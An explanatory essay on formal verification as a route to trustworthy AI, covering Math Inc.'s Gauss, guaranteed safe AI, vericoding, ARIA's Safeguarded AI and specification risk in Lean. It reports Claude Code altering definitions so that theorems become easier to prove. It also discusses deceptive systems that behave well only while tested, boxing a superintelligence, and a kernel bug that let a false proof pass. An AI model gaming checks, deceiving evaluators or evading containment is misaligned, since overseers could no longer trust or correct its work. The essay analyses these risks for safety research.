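# Math Inc.'s case for formal verification as a route to trustworthy AI reasoning

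## Math Inc.'s argument that proofs make AI output trustworthy

Formal verification means writing a proof, which a computer can check, that a mathematical statement is true or that a system meets a stated requirement. For decades this was slow, and people did it mainly for a few famous theorems and for software whose failure would do serious damage. AI has made it much less work, and several companies now build AI systems that write such proofs. Math Inc., a company in San Francisco, argues that checked proofs let people rely on an AI's output without relying on the AI itself, and that the same method will eventually lead to a superintelligence they can trust.

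Jesse Han, Math Inc.'s chief executive, also founded Morph Labs, which builds cloud computing for AI agents. He gave the 2025 talk *The infrastructure for the singularity* as Morph's head. Math Inc. grew out of Morph's work on proofs. In June 2025 a Morph system called Trinity wrote about 3,500 lines of checked proof that the abc conjecture, a claim about the prime factors of a, b and a + b, holds for almost all triples of numbers. Morph Labs' *The abc conjecture almost always* presents this as part of a "Verified Superintelligence project", and Math Inc. now lists the theorem first in its own record. Christian Szegedy, an AI researcher who had promoted the underlying idea since 2019, was Morph's chief scientist in September 2025, according to TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025). Jared Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician, works with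 Han at Math Inc. The two co-wrote Electric Sheep's 2026 essay *Autoformalization is Required for Sovereignty* with the investor Tarun Chitra and a writer from Robot, a firm that has invested in the company. Its list of the Math Inc. team does not include Szegedy.

### Finding a proof and checking one

Gauss, Math Inc.'s AI agent, writes in Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant. A complete Lean file can be three lines long:

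```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 :=
  ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines a word: a number n is odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1. The next line is the formal statement, the claim that 3 is odd. The last line is the proof, which supplies k = 1 and has Lean confirm by calculation that 3 = 2·1 + 1. If the proof supplies k = 2 instead, Lean rejects the file, since 2·2 + 1 is 5. In *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura, who created the language, uses this same error to show what its users have to trust: "You only need to trust the small kernel."

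Lean expands each proof, whether a person or a program wrote it, into a full record of inferences, and a component called the kernel checks every inference against a fixed set of rules. In *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, Naskrecki puts the kernel's size at a couple of thousand lines of code. The language model that proposed the proof and the search program that guided it can make many errors, because their output counts only after the kernel accepts it.

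Finding a proof requires search. At each step, a prover can use any of the roughly 280,000 results in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, or invent a new one, and most choices don't lead to a proof. Checking a finished proof requires no search because the proof already specifies the rule and inputs for each step. The difference is visible in large proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that its model Claude took 11 days in 2026 to write a complete, 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem. According to Asher's *Formalize everything, now!* (2026), checking it takes 15 hours on a single processor core and up to 300 GB of memory. That is demanding by the standards of a laptop, but no human referee will read 13 million lines.

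### What Gauss proved, and what people did

Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate human-written mathematics into formal statements and proofs. In September 2025, Math Inc. announced its first large autoformalization result with Gauss, a formalization of the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number and tightly bounds the error. The mathematicians Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao had set this formalization as a challenge in January 2024 (Lichtman and Han, 2025, *Gauss*). Math Inc. reports that it contains about 25,000 lines and 1,100 theorems and definitions, and that it was produced with "targeted human scaffolding and review".

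Gauss relied on considerable human help. Auguste Poiroux (2025), a Math Inc. researcher answering Lean users' questions in the thread *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, explained that people wrote the blueprint, a document that splits the argument into small lemmas and records which depend on which. When Gauss failed on a lemma, it returned an analysis, and a mathematician added intermediate steps. People also checked the critical Lean statements by hand. Gauss's statement of a lemma was occasionally wrong, and later steps sometimes skipped the bad lemma and sometimes used it. Several files were adapted from Kontorovich and Tao's project. People had also broken the argument for Trinity's earlier result into 67 lemmas, as Quinn Dougherty (2025) noted in *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, a newsletter on mathematical safety guarantees for AI.

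Early in 2026, Gauss completed a formal proof of the 8-dimensional case of sphere packing, the problem of fitting equal balls together as densely as possible. Maryna Viazovska had solved that case in 2016 and, with collaborators, the 24-dimensional case soon after. She and a student, Sidharth Hariharan, began to formalize the 8-dimensional proof in March 2024 and gathered a team. When Gauss took over the remainder, the team had a blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gauss finished in five days and left 80,000 lines, which a further pass cut to 60,000. The team had expected to need six more months. In a 2026 preprint, Jeremy Avigad, Hariharan's doctoral adviser, credited Gauss's success to "almost two years of creative work, scaffolding, and planning" by the human participants.

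Gauss needed less human help with the 24-dimensional case. "We only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else," Poiroux told Scientific American, and the agent turned that paper into around 120,000 lines of Lean. Math Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) reports that this took two weeks and that Gauss looked up further literature on its own. The two cases together reached 500,000 lines before pruning and about 200,000 after. However, Gauss could build on the 8-dimensional project, which had already defined packings and their density in Lean.

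Other systems have since surpassed these numbers. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, the mathematician Scott Armstrong (2026) describes working with collaborators to formalize a classic theorem on the equations of fluid flow in roughly 48 hours and 414,000 lines. So the company was right to bet that machines would soon formalize research mathematics, whether or not Gauss remains the leading system.

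### The argument in the company's terms

The following is a rough reconstruction of Math Inc.'s case, drawn from its vision page, Morph's posts and the investor essay. The company has never set it out as a formal argument.

1. AI output outgrows human review. Code, proofs and automated decisions multiply while the capacity to audit them does not, so "the scarce asset becomes correctness", as Han, Lichtman and their co-authors put it.
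2. A checked proof needs no trust in its author. "One need not know the details of a proof to trust its result," according to Math Inc.'s *A new dawn*, the vision page, provided that a computer has verified it. Morph had already claimed, in *Trinity* (2025), that its system's output "requires no trust in the AI system itself".
3. Proofs and programs are the same kind of object, so skill at checked mathematics carries over to checked software.
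4. Checked proofs give a clean reward for training AI, so the systems that write them can keep improving.
5. Therefore formal mathematics leads to "verified superintelligence" that is "aligned by default". Morph's 2025 post "Verified Superintelligence" called the goal "trustless alignment".

Evidence for the first premise came in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers at once, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports an average working time of three hours per result. Referees cannot keep up with that pace. DeMillo and Lipton, two long-standing critics of formal verification, also argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) that human attention is scarce, but they see this as a reason to slow the output of papers rather than automate refereeing.

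The same release bears on the second premise. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and that three papers, all without Lean code, have since been retracted over a sign error. Three retractions are few, and the unchecked papers may have differed in other ways, but a sign error in a proof step is the kind of mistake Lean's kernel catches.

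The third premise rests on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a discovery in logic built into Lean's design. In most programming languages every value has a type, such as "number" or "list of names", and the compiler reports an error when types do not match. In Lean a proposition is also a type, and a proof of the proposition is a value of that type. The claim `odd 3` above is a type, and the pair in the last line, a number and a proof about that number, is a value of that type. A proof that A implies B is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Checking a proof is therefore the same operation as checking the types in a program. This means a programmer can write a sorting function whose type requires it to return a list and a proof that the list is in order and contains the same items as the input, and the kernel will reject any version that sorts incorrectly.

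Han, Lichtman and their co-authors conclude that verifying mathematics and verifying software "are the same skill". This is true for the checker but only half true for the people or AI systems doing the work. A mathematician usually starts from a theorem somebody has already stated, while most software has no specification, meaning a formal statement of what it must do or must never do. They acknowledge this a few paragraphs later: "the real bottleneck is specification." That could have been disputed in mid-2025, based on results reproduced in Dougherty's newsletter from Verina, a benchmark of 189 coding tasks in Lean. The best model then tested wrote sound and complete specifications 51% of the time but successful proofs only 3.6% of the time. Proofs have since become easy to produce, at least in mathematics, which leaves specification as the harder part.

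The fourth premise goes back to *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2019), which presents autoformalization as the most promising route for machines to learn general reasoning in mathematics and computer science. Morph's post gave a newer version of the argument. Reasoning models improve by reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward normally depends on a known answer or a set of test cases, but a proof checker makes these unnecessary. The model attempts a statement nobody has proved, Lean accepts or rejects the attempt, and that result determines the reward, so a fluent but false proof earns nothing. *VIASM Mini-Course · Hanoi 2026 · Lecture 6* (Naskrecki, 2026) lists this method among the standard ones.

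In autumn 2026 Lichtman extended the programme by calling for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which would formalize all known mathematics in an estimated 10 billion lines of Lean. He compares it to the Human Genome Project. Asher describes the proposal as a request for coordination among universities, AI laboratories, philanthropy and government. It is not a Math Inc. programme, and Asher, who endorses it, wants the library to be independent of any single company. Kevin Buzzard leads the human effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), he, Avigad and colleagues share the goal but warn that a rushed formalization could do "lasting damage".

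### Where the trust goes

Premise 2 is central to the case, and taken narrowly it is sound. The checks made in January 2026, after Han told Hariharan that Gauss had finished the 8-dimensional proof, show how it works in practice. The Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project* recounts that the human team confirmed that Gauss had left their definitions unaltered and that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms, looked for tricks that might fool the system, and ran a separate checking tool. They did not ask how Gauss reasoned or what Math Inc. had trained it on, and they now relied on the kernel and the formal statement rather than on Gauss. The statement, which the team had written themselves, is a single line equating the best possible density in 8 dimensions with that of a known arrangement. It rests on a handful of definitions that a specialist can read in an afternoon instead of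 reading 60,000 lines of proof.

Proof-checking kernels have had bugs, and a formal statement can differ from what its readers think it means. Verification also offers less protection when the AI writes both the statement and the proof. The Manifund proposal *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has occasionally changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. It therefore proposes that people write the statements and AI write only the proofs. This division of labour is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement takes one line.

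Han, Lichtman and their co-authors also make a political claim, that checked proofs let anyone verify a result "without institutional permission". Benjamin Friedman, the mathematician who wrote the essay *Proofs and Prompts*, believes theorems that Lean has checked but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because most believers have not studied the argument themselves. The objection has some force when a check needs 300 GB of memory. But relying on a checker differs from relying on an AI company's assurance that its model is reliable, because a sceptic can repeat the check. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people who had no connection with its origin ran it through a checker that Joachim Breitner had just built (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

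DeMillo and Lipton also make a deeper objection, which they first made with Alan Perlis in 1979. They argue that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge when people have read, criticised, generalised and absorbed it, and that a machine check skips all of this. What happened after the sphere-packing project partly supports them. Gauss's code included separate proofs of trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2, and the human team eventually found it easier to discard the 8-dimensional code and redo the work, with other AI help, than to clean it up. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write that Math Inc.'s effort, beyond demonstrating the technology, "contributed nothing to mathematics". That is a serious failing if the aim is understanding. But it does not weaken the narrower claim that the theorem, as stated, is true, which is enough for someone who only needs to rely on the result.

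### From checked outputs to aligned systems

The step to the fifth premise is much harder to justify. A proof certifies a conclusion but carries no information about the motives or thinking that produced it, because the kernel examines only the finished chain of inferences. A system that wants to help and one that is waiting for a chance to do harm can submit the same proof, and the kernel will accept it from both. The kernel also gives the same result whether a model found the proof by insight, by luck or by copying, so the check does not cover reasoning in the everyday sense.

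Nothing in the premises supports the idea that training a system on checked proofs gives it good aims as well as skill. The reward in premise 4 favours any output that passes the checker on the statements the system is given. This teaches the system to prove things, but a system can be excellent at that and have almost any aims. If the system also chooses the statements, the reward favours easy ones.

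The other reading is that safety comes from the check itself, applied to everything a superintelligence produces. This is closer to Morph's promise of AI "whose safety doesn't depend on faith in their training process or architecture". This reading needs premises that the company has not argued for. Every output that could do harm would have to pass through the checker, including advice, messages and actions in the world as well as code. Somebody would have to write specifications that rule out every harm people care about. And whoever runs the system would have to keep enforcing the check even when a rival without one is moving faster. The company seems to recognise part of the difficulty, since its vision page calls for solutions to pass "validation", meaning conformance to the informal constraints of a task, as well as verification. But a kernel cannot check an informal constraint. The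 page says the systems will validate themselves, which would mean relying again on the AI's own judgement, as the proofs were meant to avoid.

Dougherty commented that Morph's post "describes effectively a boxing strategy, not alignment". In AI safety, boxing means controlling how an AI interacts with the world, which would be unnecessary if the AI were aligned. In that sense, "trustless alignment" is close to a contradiction, since the reason for requiring proofs is that nobody trusts the system producing them. Dougherty was not certain that the distinction mattered and wondered whether it was a "narcissism of small differences".

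The best reply on Math Inc.'s behalf is that, for some uses, the AI's goals do not matter. An engineer who receives a sorting function with a proof that it sorts has no practical need to know its author's goals, just as Hariharan's team did not need to know Gauss's. Treating the AI as an untrusted generator and checking its output is a respectable way to build software, and the protection does not weaken as the generator becomes more capable, so long as the checker and the specification remain sound.

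The argument applies only to what the specification covers. Dougherty's newsletter describes a prototype in which a language model must deliver each piece of code with a proof that the code is safe from one common attack, which reaches files outside a permitted folder. The user can check that proof without trusting the model. But the proof doesn't show whether the code does its job or leaks data in some other way, so the user must still rely on the model's competence and intentions for those. A theorem's specification leaves almost nothing uncovered, but for an agent that sends email, spends money and rewrites its own tools, nearly everything is uncovered unless somebody can first state formally which effects on the world are acceptable and how the world will respond to the agent's actions.

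## Guaranteed safe AI and other provable-safety proposals

Several AI researchers have proposed describing mathematically how the world responds to an AI system, stating which effects are acceptable, and proving that the system keeps to them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined this family of proposals. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent researchers who warn of catastrophic risk from AI, and Christian Szegedy, who later became Morph's chief scientist.

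### Why prove things about effects

An AI's answer can be correct and still do harm. For example, a program might prove that a DNA sequence encodes the protein a customer requested, but the protein might be a toxin. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish input–output relations, which a checker can verify by examining the answer, from input–outcome relations, which depend on what happens when someone uses the answer and nearly always determine whether it does harm.

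Developers mostly look for harmful outcomes by testing, but testing can miss them. Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. A deceptive system could also recognise a test and behave well until the test ends.

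A proof covers every case its premises allow, including cases that no tester thought of. It also makes the premises explicit, so a regulator or a rival can dispute them. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that aircraft and nuclear plants already have to meet standards of this general kind, and that nuclear treaties have worked partly because each side could verify the other's actions without trusting it. The strongest reason to go beyond Math Inc.'s proposal is that a proof about an AI system's answer doesn't give assurance about the effects of its actions. People will need that assurance if AI systems are going to run power grids or order chemicals.

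### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification states which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that, if the world behaves as the model describes, the AI meets the specification.

In one of the paper's examples, DNA synthesis, the world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification requires the system to refuse sequences that could help make pathogens or toxic chemicals. For each sequence, the verifier has to show that the risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit.

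Under the definition, the specification should also encode the levels of risk that a society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification, overestimating the possibilities where it can't be exact.

People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can list people's possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities, instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every behaviour on the list. For example, a self-driving car's guarantee might have to hold whether a pedestrian stops, walks or runs. With a longer list, the verifier can prove fewer of the car's manoeuvres safe.

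The strongest form of guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification on every input. A weaker form is a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation, and weaker still is an estimate of that limit which converges on the right value as the verifier gets more computing time. All of these are relative to the world model, and a footnote in the paper gives a simple way to allow for errors in it. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a 1,000-step plan, this lower limit is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million and about 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

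Long plans need very accurate models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest authorising an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. They also want a monitor to detect signs that the world model is wrong, and a backup controller, because some systems, such as a moving car, can't safely be left without one.

The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

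| Part | Weakest grades | Middle grades | Strongest grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none. 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people made. 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
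| Specification (0–7) | 0: none. 1: human judges' intuitions. 2: rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties. 4: formal logic in which neural networks stand for some human concepts. 5: AI-written parts that people have audited | 6: handwritten rules for comprehensive safety. 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no guarantee. 1–3: tests, from improvised to randomised. 4–5: automated search for failures | 6–7: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever. 8: the same, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero. 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

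Dalrymple and colleagues say that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Gauss's sphere-packing proofs would count as level 9 on that scale. They would also get the top grade for a world model, but only because a theorem about spheres involves no claims about the world. The guarantee for an agent that negotiates with suppliers, by contrast, could rest on a level 2 or 3 model of how suppliers behave. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a system to mix grades, with rigorous models of its sensors and looser ones of society.

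The paper describes Szegedy's autoformalization programme as one way to build a verifier. During training, the AI would interact only with a theorem prover, so it would have few chances to learn how to influence anything else. The technology that Math Inc. is developing supplies one of the scheme's three parts, and the other two still need people who understand power grids, pathogens or traffic.

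### Tegmark and Omohundro's "only path"

A year earlier, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had made a bolder claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that proof is the only route to AI that people can be sure of controlling. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have a finite number of states, they reason, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently capable AI may find that way and, if malicious, will use it.

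For a computer considered alone, the reasoning works in principle, since a checker could go through every state. It is weaker for a computer connected to the world. A missing proof may only mean that the axioms describe the surroundings so loosely that they allow a violation that would not happen in the real world. A true property may also have no proof short enough for anyone to find. The lack of a proof does mean that there is no guarantee. Tegmark and Omohundro make this more modest point too, when they distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people have good reason to be confident that it is.

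Their plan extends proof from software to machines. Proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s, is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Provably compliant hardware would run only this kind of software. Secure chips would enforce "provable contracts", which require a device to check a formal rule before it acts. If a terrorist group tried to use AI to make and release a virus, the design software, the graphics chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, and each could stop the attack. This would require a worldwide industry standard, and somebody would have to write "safe for humans" as a formal rule for every device.

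The 2023 plan would also keep neural networks mostly out of the finished product. Tegmark and Omohundro consider them too messy to verify and want AI to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code. They concede that an AI might already have to be as capable as a human before it could explain all its own knowledge in code, which some researchers would call too late. As an alternative, they propose having a second AI study the first one's internal workings and extract the algorithms.

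### Vericoding

Tegmark has since concentrated on the software part of the plan. A person writes a specification, an AI writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it, and a small checker confirms the proof. Tegmark calls this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a user describes a program in plain English and accepts what the AI produces. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) said that a checker needs only 300 lines of Python. Tegmark also said that if Bengio discovered a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask for the method as code and verify it rather than put Bengio at the controls.

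The first large test was *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark. The benchmark contains 12,504 formal specifications in the languages Lean, Dafny and Verus (a verifier for Rust). In one task, the model must write a program that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of 0s and 1s. The specification requires the output to contain only 0s and 1s and its value to equal the sum of the inputs' values, but the model can choose the method of addition. On most tasks, a model had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The researchers also scanned for known tricks, such as leaving in Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

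Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers for much of the proof, while Lean requires the steps to be written out, and the three sets of tasks also differ. Adding a plain-language description made no significant difference. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. These figures are for 2025 models, before AI systems wrote Lean proofs millions of lines long. However, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, still uses the benchmark as its main broad test.

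Vericoding avoids much of the difficulty of a world model because people deploy the program instead of the neural network. However, it covers only the knowledge that AI can extract from the network as code. Tegmark conjectures that this share will grow with the network's intelligence, and the whole proposal depends on that. AI could plausibly extract a rocket's guidance system as code. It is much less clear that anyone could extract a good doctor's or negotiator's skill, let alone write its specification. Tegmark's group is meanwhile working on a more tractable problem, verifying the messaging app Signal.

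### What became of Safeguarded AI

The most ambitious attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funder of high-risk research. David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper, designed the programme and directed it from its start. Ammann recounts its two original aims in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. The first was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The second was to use that success to build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

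ARIA had planned to fund a dedicated machine-learning team to build AI that could use the programme's mathematical tools. In November 2025, just before applications closed, it stopped the selection. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had beaten his expectations, so the skills the team was supposed to develop would probably emerge without it. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

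ARIA then cancelled the planned second phase of projects on cyber-physical systems, such as supply chains and power grids, and turned to cybersecurity. The first-phase projects continued. The original plan had assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous AI from open release. ARIA wrote on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the speed of progress had falsified this hypothesis. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before its launch, became director, and Dalrymple became technical advisor.

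Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The revised programme, due to end in late 2027, is building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents model systems and prove things about them. It puts cybersecurity first because the need is urgent and an earlier US military programme showed that formally verified components could withstand sustained attack, even on a crewed helicopter. For the first demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for infrastructure that communicates over the internet.

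For now, the programme has moved much of the way towards vericoding. It aims first to guarantee things that AI makes, and only later to guarantee how AI-controlled systems behave in domains such as energy and medical devices. ARIA cites the speed of AI and the politics of coordination as its reasons, and does not cite a failed attempt at a world model. But the cancelled phase will not provide the large-scale demonstration that the original proposal needed. The programme also assumes that AI agents can help without anyone trusting them blindly. In the new thesis, Ammann lists as an open question how much they can help if they are not fairly aligned and reliable, which also matters for Math Inc.

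### Dalrymple's change of mind

Dalrymple now thinks alignment is easier than he did when he designed the programme. In *Dialogue* (2026), a written exchange with Gabriel Alfour about whether goodness is a natural concept, he argues that recent language models have grasped what it means to be good, which makes alignment "much much easier than I had thought". Alfour disagrees, reporting that models regularly try to deceive him. Dalrymple grants that they often deceive users and says they don't yet act robustly on the concept of goodness. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a conversation with Vals from the same month, he still called a 5–8% risk unacceptable.

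Dalrymple's view of containment has changed less. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he said that people could still build a box that a superintelligence would be unable to escape for decades. To use it safely, they would give it problems with exactly one right answer. A request for a protective mask, for example, might include some 50 ranked criteria, down to the smoothness of the surface, so that only one design satisfied them all. The AI could only refuse or provide the design with a proof that it was unique, which would leave no room to hide a message or a flaw. Dalrymple guesses that such tasks account for 5–12% of GDP.

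He has given up hope that everyone with enough computing power would agree to work this way. He cites China's effort to make its own advanced chip-making machines, which in his view has ended the prospect of a joint slowdown. He expects both rogue and aligned AI systems, and he wants the aligned ones to use formal tools to prove things to one another and form a defensive coalition. That plan assumes that some AI has good aims, which the containment plan was designed not to require. His evidence for those aims comes largely from long conversations with models, and he admits that he can't pass it on to others. This gives readers little reason to drop the case for proof, but the leading advocate of containment no longer expects the world to adopt containment.

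### Verification, validation and the three proposals

Math Inc. distinguishes verification, which checks that a solution meets its formal specification, from validation, which checks that it meets the informal constraints of the task. All three proposals automate verification. As *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* explains, a proof closes the gap between a specification and its implementation, but an attacker can still exploit the gap between the specification and the world.

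Validation means closing that second gap. In vericoding, whoever writes the specification does this. In guaranteed safe AI, the public and its experts judge whether the specification forbids the right things, while scientists and monitoring software look for errors in the world model. Math Inc. expects its systems to do much of the validation themselves.

| | Math Inc. | Vericoding | Guaranteed safe AI |
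|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof establishes | A theorem, or that a program meets its specification | That a program meets its specification on every permitted input | That a system's effects are acceptable, or that the probability of harm is below a limit |
| What users must assume | The kernel is sound and the formal statement says what they meant | The same for the checker and specification, and that the hardware runs the program correctly | All of this, and that the world model is accurate and covers every effect that matters |
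| Who writes the specification | Mathematicians in some projects, Gauss in others | People, with AI assistance | People, ideally after public deliberation; AI may draft parts for them to audit |
| What follows about an AI acting in the world | Nothing directly | The finished program keeps to its specification; nothing follows about the AI that wrote it | A limit on harm, while the world model holds and every action passes the verifier |

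## Whether a checked proof says what its users meant

All three proposals assume that a formal statement matches what people meant by it. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the risk of a mismatch "specification risk" and leave it to people to manage, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement is what people intended. The match should be easiest to get right in mathematics and software, because numbers and bytes have exact definitions, unlike a concept such as "harm".

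### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The blog Xena, which is for mathematicians learning Lean, gives this version as a warning:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and if a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ and cⁿ both equal 0. To fix the statement, the author has to require that a, b and c be greater than 0.

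This slip would probably do little damage. The kernel would reject every attempted proof, and somebody would eventually reread the statement. A slip that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author had remembered to exclude zero but typed `n = 3` instead of `n ≥ 3`. The result would be a true theorem, known since the eighteenth century, and Lean would accept a proof of it under the name "Fermat's Last Theorem". A false statement can also do harm as an assumption, because anything follows from a falsehood. A theorem that began "if Fermat's Last Theorem holds" and used the version that allows zero would be worthless, even if Lean had checked its proof.

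### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

Xena recommends four questions for anyone deciding whether Lean code, especially AI-written code, really establishes a theorem:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it take advantage of a bug in the kernel?

OpenAI's October 2026 release shows why the match needs checking. Lean code accompanied 290 of its results, but in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena's author suspects that it published before some of the formalizations were complete. Still, a reader who took Lean code as confirmation of the main result would have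 been wrong about 13% of the time, counting only the cases where the theorem is missing altogether. Avigad and colleagues add that many of the release's informal and formal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways".

A formal statement can depend on too many definitions to check at a glance. Axiom, an AI company, recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, which are several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. Its statement takes five lines in Tau Ceti, an AI-written Lean library, but the file imports over 250,000 lines of other code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Xena's author has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. A Lean statement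 of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

Compiling the code mostly takes computing power. Xena reports that compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

Code can also compile and prove something other than what it appears to prove. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that an author can redefine the natural numbers or the basic operations on them, so a line can look just like Fermat's Last Theorem and mean something else. A tool called comparator guards against this. A person writes the statement in a separate file in an environment they trust. Comparator then builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, exports it, and checks outside the sandbox that it proves the same statement. The Lean manual recommends this for high-risk uses such as competitions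 with large prizes. Users still have to write the right statement in the separate file and make the assumptions listed on the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, including that the sandbox is secure and the kernel is correct.

A related dispute is about whether a Lean proof supports the written proof published with it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and published one proof in ordinary mathematical language and another in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the two proofs do not correspond. Avigad and colleagues nonetheless have little doubt that the result is correct, because of the Lean check; they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. Both groups can be right, because the Lean proof supports the Lean statement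 whatever route it takes, but does not support a written argument that takes a different route.

Bastounis and colleagues also present a theoretical result that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case, so no translator can be guaranteed to be faithful for every text. The result is less worrying for any particular theorem, because a problem that can't be solved in general can still be solved in many particular cases, as when programmers prove that a particular program stops.

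### The kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, both accepted the disproof.

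The fault lay in how the kernel handled nested types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To process such a type, the kernel builds an auxiliary one. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), this step dropped parameters that the type's contents never mentioned, so the kernel never checked them. Someone could put a meaningless expression in one of these parameters and get the kernel to accept a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the expression, so they had to write code that passed it directly to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour.

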